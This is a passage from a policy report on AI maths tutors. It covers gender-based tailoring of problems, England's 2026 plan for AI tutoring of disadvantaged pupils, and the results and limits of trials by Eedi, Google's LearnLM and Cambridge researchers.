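In many schools, students share devices, and a confident boy may do all the typing while a girl watches. Making students take turns should give both of them practice. VSO's *Building Foundational Learning Through Technology in Sierra Leone* describes a project that compared ways of sharing, using ordinary learning software rather than an AI tutor. Children in the first three years of primary school used it for 12 weeks in 24 schools. Some had a tablet each, some shared one between two, and some followed lessons on a projector.

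All three groups improved more than children in comparison schools, with no significant differences between the three. In the comparison schools, boys were ahead of girls in maths and their lead grew during the study. In schools with the software, girls and boys did equally well.

The comparison between shared and individual use is imperfect because some classes that were meant to share had spare tablets and used them individually, while some that were meant to have one tablet per child ran short and shared. The reported gains, between 1.3 and 2.4 SD, are many times larger than education trials normally find, partly because the children started with very low scores. The project compared numbers of children per device and did not test rules for taking turns.

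In the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, every pair of students had to take turns typing, so the effect of turn-taking on the girls' results is unknown. A better test would require half the pairs to take turns, let the other half decide who types, record who typed in every pair, and then test each student alone.

VSO's teachers said that boys picked up the technology faster and that girls found the tablets difficult to use. This may have been true in the first few lessons, but the girls learned as much as the boys. A developer relying on the teachers' description might have built a simpler version for girls, giving them less maths because of a problem that did not show up in their scores.

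### One maths problem, tailored two ways

Setting word problems in contexts that interest the student is the easiest form of tailoring with a language model, which can rewrite any problem in seconds. The claim is that students try harder when they care about the subject, and that a familiar setting helps them picture the problem and notice an absurd answer.

Take a girl who has told the tutor that she plays football, and a problem that comes down to 60 + 8n = 180.

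| Basis for the context | Problem |
|---|---|
| None | A club has $180. A room costs $60 and each member's badge costs $8. How many badges can it buy? |
| Her stated interest | Your football team has $180. A pitch costs $60 and each player's shirt costs $8. How many shirts can it buy? |
| Her gender | You have $180 for a birthday party. A room costs $60 and each guest's bracelet kit costs $8. How many guests can you invite? |

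Both versions require the same algebra and have the same answer, 15. The football version is based on something the student said, which she can correct if she gives up football. The party version is based on a guess about girls, and her answers to the equation will not correct it.

Supporters of tailoring by gender can fairly reply that guessing interests from gender is better than choosing at random. A class might have 15 boys and 15 girls, with ten boys and five girls preferring football and the rest preferring music. Giving football to the boys and music to the girls would suit 20 of the 30 students, compared with about 15 if the tutor chose at random. Schools already record gender, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire.

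But asking students whether they like football suits all 30 and takes one question. The gender rule is wrong for ten students, the girls who like football and the boys who do not. They are also the most likely to be harmed by it, because every week the tutor would show them a stereotype of girls and boys that does not fit them. The other 20 would get problems they like, but they would see the same stereotype.

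Nobody has shown how much harm a tutor does by tailoring problems to a student's gender. A few problems about bracelets may have no effect on a student who sees far stronger stereotypes every day, but a tutor might have more influence because it appears to know her personally. The gain from gender tailoring is just as uncertain, and asking students what interests them captures more of it, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use gender.

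Stated interests have drawbacks too. They reflect what other people expect of girls and boys, especially if the tutor offers only a short menu of stereotyped options, such as fashion and racing cars. A student who gets only football problems may tire of them, or fail to recognise the same equation in an exam question about taxis. Developers can offer everyone the same broad menu, mix in other contexts and let students switch the feature off. They also need to check that the rewritten problems are equally hard, since an audit of explanations found that models changed the difficulty when told about a student's background.

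Existing trials of language-model tutors provide little evidence on whether any of this improves learning. In Benin City, every pair of students used an opening prompt with an instruction for Copilot to use local names and customs, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of that instruction. A trial could randomly assign students to neutral problems, problems matched to stated interests, or problems matched to gender, but it would need to be large. In the imaginary class, matching by interest and matching by gender lead to different problems for only a third of the students, so the average difference between those two groups would be a third of the benefit of a good match. Detecting that difference would take nine times as many students as detecting the full benefit. Researchers could reduce that to three times as many by asking about interests beforehand and comparing only the students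 who would get different problems under the two methods.

### Non-binary learners

Researchers know almost nothing about how non-binary students use AI tutors or what they learn from them. The surveys above and the trials in the earlier sections compare only men with women or boys with girls. One reason is that even a large trial would include few non-binary students. If 2 percent of students were non-binary, a trial the size of the one in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, would include about 35. Even if researchers assigned those students individually, they could reliably detect only an effect of nearly 1 SD or more.

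Audits can cover small groups more easily, because researchers can invent as many student profiles as they need. Gupta and colleagues included non-binary students and mostly found no significant differences by gender. Alex, the third student in Du and colleagues' audit, had no stated gender, which is not the same as being non-binary. Neither audit measured what real students thought of the replies.

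A tutor that picks its examples by gender has no sensible way to pick them for non-binary students. It has to treat them as girls or boys, probably based on a school record or first name, or invent a third set of stereotypes. Adding a "non-binary" option to the profile would correct the record, but a teacher or parent who can see the profile may then learn something the student had not chosen to tell them. The tutor can set the football problem without recording the student's gender.

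## England's plan for AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils

The UK government plans to make AI tutors available to schools in England by the end of 2027, mainly to help pupils whose families cannot afford private tuition. The most relevant British trials so far come from Eedi, one of the companies developing the tools. In the larger of its two trials, a supervised AI tutor helped pupils correct mistakes about as well as expert human tutors. But after ten weeks, neither kind of tutor had raised scores on a standardised maths test.

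### What the government has promised

The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* set out the plan in January 2026. The figure of 450,000 covers all pupils in Years 9 to 11 (aged 13 to 16) who get free school meals and so could be offered a tutor, whether or not they would use one. In April, the government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* limited the tools to Years 9 and 10 but kept the same figure. If the three year groups are similar in size, Years 9 and 10 contain only about 300,000 such pupils.

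The tools will cover English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. They must follow the national curriculum, help pupils who get stuck, and show teachers where each pupil is struggling. The April announcement offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each. Kenney reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that the winners were Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech. They share £2.88 million, or £360,000 each, which matches the original offer plus 20 percent VAT.

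This money pays for research and prototypes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) will buy any finished tools separately, according to its contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. The companies will own their prototypes, but DSIT will own the quality standard they develop with schools and will share it with their competitors. The notice describes the AI tutors already on sale as limited in "quantity, scope and evidence base", a more cautious account than the press releases give.

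Every tool must meet the Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI. A government team is also working with hundreds of teachers on benchmarks to check that models are accurate, safe and suitable for pupils' ages. Passing these benchmarks would show that a model is fit to try in a classroom, but not that pupils learn from it. Companies need parental permission to train AI on pupils' work. Bidders also had to explain how pupils with different needs could use their product.

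It is less clear where pupils will use the tools. The April announcement promised "classroom ready" tools, tested under teacher supervision. But Susan Acland-Hood, the most senior official at the Department for Education, told MPs that they were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". Homework depends much more on the pupil's initiative, and struggling students in Tennessee seldom asked their AI tutor for help even in supervised sessions. It also requires a device at home. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reports that pupils will get the tools free and that the government hopes to help those without technology at home, but the £325 million that the government has added for connectivity is for schools.

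### The case from private tutoring

In its case for AI tutors, the government points out that only one in four disadvantaged pupils achieves at least a grade 5 in both English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, compared with over half of other pupils. One-to-one tutoring can add about five months' progress, but it can cost thousands of pounds a year, so wealthier children are far more likely to get it. The government argues that if software could come close to the quality of a human tutor, every pupil could have this support.

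The five-month figure refers to human tutors. School Vacancies, a teaching jobs site, traces it to a research summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests ways of helping disadvantaged pupils. The charity also reports a trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive program with a virtual tutor, in 63 English primary schools. Pupils used it for about half an hour a week and made one extra month's progress. Older pupils might gain more from a tutor that can hold a conversation, but this is unproven.

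Even a useful gain could leave most of the gap. If results follow a bell curve, the difference between a 25 percent and a 50 percent pass rate is about 0.67 standard deviations (SD). The government's schools white paper aims to halve the gap between poorer children and their peers. Poorer pupils would then have to gain about 0.34 SD more than the rest, which would raise their pass rate to about 37 percent. An extra gain of 0.1 SD, respectable for educational software, would raise it to about 28 percent. AI tutors would not have to produce the full 0.34 SD alone, but they would have to be unusually effective to produce much of it.

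### A first trial with a tutor checking every message

On Eedi's maths platform, each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question corresponds to a particular misconception, so a pupil's answer gives some indication of why they went wrong. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10 at five schools.

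Pupils were randomly assigned to receive either prewritten hints or a tutoring chat after a mistake. At the start of each chat, either a human tutor or LearnLM was randomly chosen to lead it. When LearnLM led, a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote each of its messages before the pupil saw it.

| Result after a mistake | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
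| Same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question before getting any help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.4 to 12.4), so human tutors may have been slightly better. Eedi suggests that LearnLM asked pupils to examine their own reasoning, while human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could.

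Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, and 76.4 percent with at most a character or two changed. (Eedi's press release gives 82.3 percent, apparently because Eedi added percentages of the edited messages to a percentage of all messages.) The tutors found no harmful content and five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

This is reassuring about accuracy, but it does not show how LearnLM would perform alone, because no group used it unsupervised. Of the tutors' edits, 44 percent changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and another 20 percent changed the tone. Nobody knows how many pupils would have given up without the edits. If edits were spread randomly across messages, about three-quarters of chats with five AI messages would contain at least one. LearnLM also wrote its later drafts in conversations that a tutor might already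 have steered.

Ben Caulfield, Eedi's chief executive, nonetheless called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of this quality at a cost accessible to everyone. A trained tutor read every message in the trial, so it cannot prove that, although most of the tutors valued being able to help several pupils at once. *Launched*, Eedi's post announcing the next trial, more fairly calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

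### A second trial and a flat test result

The first trial measured learning only from one topic to the next. Tutored pupils could also switch between human and AI tutors from one chat to another, so an end-of-term test could not have compared the two. The second trial, in ten schools from April to July 2026, kept each pupil on one kind of help throughout. Brazão (2026) registered the plan in advance in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*.

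| Help after a mistake | Planned number of pupils |
|---|---|
| Standard videos and practice questions | 225 |
| AI tutor given the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception | 375 |
| The same AI tutor, also given the pupil's history | 375 |
| Human tutor | 225 |

Human tutors again checked every AI message. The added history covered past results, earlier misconceptions and the pupil's place in the curriculum. Comparing the two AI groups therefore tests one kind of personalisation directly, which few trials do.

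*5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (The 74, 2026) reports that tutored pupils got 56 to 58 percent of similar follow-up questions right, whether their tutor was human or AI, compared with 43 percent for pupils with the standard help. But on Star Maths, a standardised test and the trial's main outcome, pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with the standard help, and pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower than both. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks this is because tutored pupils covered less material in more depth.

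Ten weekly lessons of about half an hour total little more than five hours, which would be worth between 0.04 and 0.09 SD at the hourly gains seen in Tennessee and Sierra Leone. Only 916 pupils took Star Maths both before and after. If they were spread across the groups as planned and their first scores explained half the variation in their second, the margin of error for comparing AI tutoring with standard help is about ±0.12 SD. This comparison could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

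The standard help was also a demanding comparison, because it had produced about two months' extra progress in an earlier trial with 2,901 pupils. The second trial therefore tested whether adding tutoring improves a program that already works, not whether Eedi is better than ordinary lessons.

Eedi announced the trial with 1,525 pupils, but The 74 reported 1,179, and 22 percent of those did not take both tests. As in Nigeria, uneven dropout between groups may have distorted the comparison.

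Adding the pupil's history made no real difference. Groot suggests that the AI tutor already had the information it needed, namely the misconception behind each wrong answer. This fits the view that evidence from a pupil's current work is more useful than background information. However, Brazão expected only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, so a modest benefit remains possible.

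Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls with the standard help. Tutored boys did worse than boys with the standard help, especially if their tutors were human. The researchers call these findings tentative and suggest that some boys may see a compulsory chat after every mistake as a sign of failure. If so, letting any pupil decline the chat would be a better remedy than a separate design for boys.

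The trial was too small to show whether AI tutoring helps poorer pupils more than others. If a quarter of the pupils who took both tests received free school meals, the margin of error on that comparison would be almost ±0.3 SD, which is close to the extra gain poorer pupils would need to halve the GCSE gap.

### Two Cambridge comparisons with human teachers

On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment released a less favourable comparison. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and the researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking". A tutor can be accurate at maths and still give weak feedback,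 since it may solve a problem correctly without working out what confused the pupil.

Ennion (2025) describes a separate experiment from the university's Faculty of Education in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*. About 150 sixth-form students (aged 16 to 18) worked on maths problems chosen to be harder than their course required. They were randomly assigned to a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo, or ordinary internet resources. Both the teacher and the AI tutor gave hints instead of answers.

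According to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), students with the teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor reported greater effort in the second half of the session than those with the teacher, which could mean that the AI kept them trying or that it made the work harder. Afterwards, 5.8 percent of the teacher's group felt stressed, compared with 19.2 percent of the AI group and 32 percent of those searching the web. These percentages match 3, 10 and 16 students, so they are only a rough guide.

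The AI tutor's middle ranking on stress is relevant to the government's plan because a pupil who would otherwise search the web alone might find the tutor a relief, while one who would otherwise have a teacher might find it a poor substitute. But the experiment lasted one session at one college, and its students had chosen to stay in education after 16.

### Software for some and human tutors for others

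The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors in Britain, told Kenney that the plan does not guarantee that an educator will be involved when a child uses the tools. Its president, John Nichols, said that one teacher could not check every conversation in a class, and asked what would happen if a child told the software about abuse or another safeguarding concern. The association wants smaller tests before a national rollout. Its members sell human tutoring, so they have an interest in the outcome, but Eedi's first trial supports their point about oversight, because tutors there changed a quarter of the AI's messages.

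In *DfE announce new AI tuition tools*, Tutor Trust welcomed the investment. A union leader quoted in The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* said that AI should "never replace face-to-face interaction". In *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, experts told Chantler-Hicks (2026) that the evidence was "in its infancy".

Acland-Hood replies that the tools will complement good classroom teaching and that the government will evaluate them carefully. According to Kenney, she told MPs that the government would drop the idea if it failed. She did not say what result would count as failure.

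The Tutors' Association is also uneasy about aiming the scheme at disadvantaged pupils. Poorer pupils could end up with software while richer ones keep their human tutors, so a policy meant to widen access to tutoring would give poorer pupils a cheaper version of it. In the scheme's defence, most poorer pupils now have no tutor, and schools cannot afford to hire one for each of them. Eedi's second trial also provides some evidence that AI can match human tutors, but the tutors in that trial typed messages to pupils during one lesson a week. A private tutor who works in person with the same child all year may help much more.

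An AI tutor could help poorer pupils without narrowing the gap between them and better-off pupils. Suppose 30 percent of better-off pupils and 10 percent of poorer pupils have a private tutor who adds five months' progress. Private tutoring then adds an average of 1.5 months across all better-off pupils and 0.5 months across all poorer ones. The table shows what might happen when an AI tutor becomes available (all the figures except the five months are invented).

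| Who uses the AI tutor, and what it adds | Better-off pupils | Poorer pupils | Gap from tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.0 month |
| Poorer pupils only: 1 month | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Everyone: 1 month | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Everyone: 1.5 months if better off, 0.5 if poorer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The government's case is most persuasive for the situation in the table's second row, but its plans look more like the third or fourth. It wants tailored help for all pupils, including the most able. The companies will own their prototypes, so they may also sell versions to families who already pay for a tutor. In Nigeria, better-off students gained more from the same AI sessions, as in the last row.

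The gap would also widen if schools used the software as a reason to cut the human tutoring that some poorer pupils already receive. Ministers say the tools will not replace face-to-face teaching, but a head teacher with a tight budget may use them that way. As a compromise, one human tutor could supervise several AI chats at once, as in Eedi's trials, but Groot considers even that too expensive to extend to everyone.

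### What the programme would have to measure

To show that the tools narrow the gap, an evaluation would have to randomise both poorer pupils and their classmates, then test whether the poorer pupils gained more from the tools. Testing only poorer pupils would be enough if their classmates never got the tools, which seems unlikely. If a quarter of pupils receive free school meals and earlier scores explain half the variation in final ones, detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the two groups' gains would take about 8,400 individually randomised pupils. Eight companies could pool their pupils to reach that number, but the result would describe the programme as a whole rather than any one tool.

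The main outcome should be an independent test taken without AI. Eedi's tutored pupils did much better on follow-up questions but no better on Star Maths, so results from inside a tool could make a weak programme look successful. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* reviewed research on AI in schools and found that gains can shrink or vanish when students work without AI. GCSE results would matter most to pupils, but pupils who start using the tools in Year 9 or 10 in 2026–27 will not sit the exams until 2028 or 2029, after the planned rollout.

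The evaluation would also need records of how much poorer pupils use the tools, particularly at home. If these pupils gained little, the records would help researchers tell whether the tutoring had failed or the pupils had hardly used it. Adding a group that does the same exercises without an AI tutor would let researchers isolate the tutor's effect, which was not possible in the Tennessee trial. Researchers should also check whether each tool's explanations become less demanding when a note is added saying that the pupil receives free school meals.

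The suppliers themselves will report on the tools' impact at the end of the pilot. This arrangement is weak unless someone independent runs the tests. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that a government-funded pilot examined companies' claims about their educational products and found most of the claims "impossible to substantiate".

Independent random assignment, at least, is practical. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, a tool from one of the eight suppliers, with Year 9 and 10 science pupils in English schools. Teachers ran the trials, but a separate online platform randomly assigned individual pupils, and the control group could not open the relevant Medly material. The trials covered four weeks of revision, so a similar design would have to run much longer to show any effect on GCSE gaps.

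Eedi has begun a trial that comes closer to what the government needs. According to The 74, it started in September 2026 with more than 15,000 students. The AI writes to them directly, and humans step in only when a conversation goes wrong. This appears to be the British trial that J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, describes in *Bridging the Gap*. That trial is meant to measure the effect on attainment gaps. Its planners based the sample size on an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is at the top of the usual range for maths software, so it may miss a smaller benefit. If the trial lasts a full school year, its results will arrive only months before the tools are due in schools.
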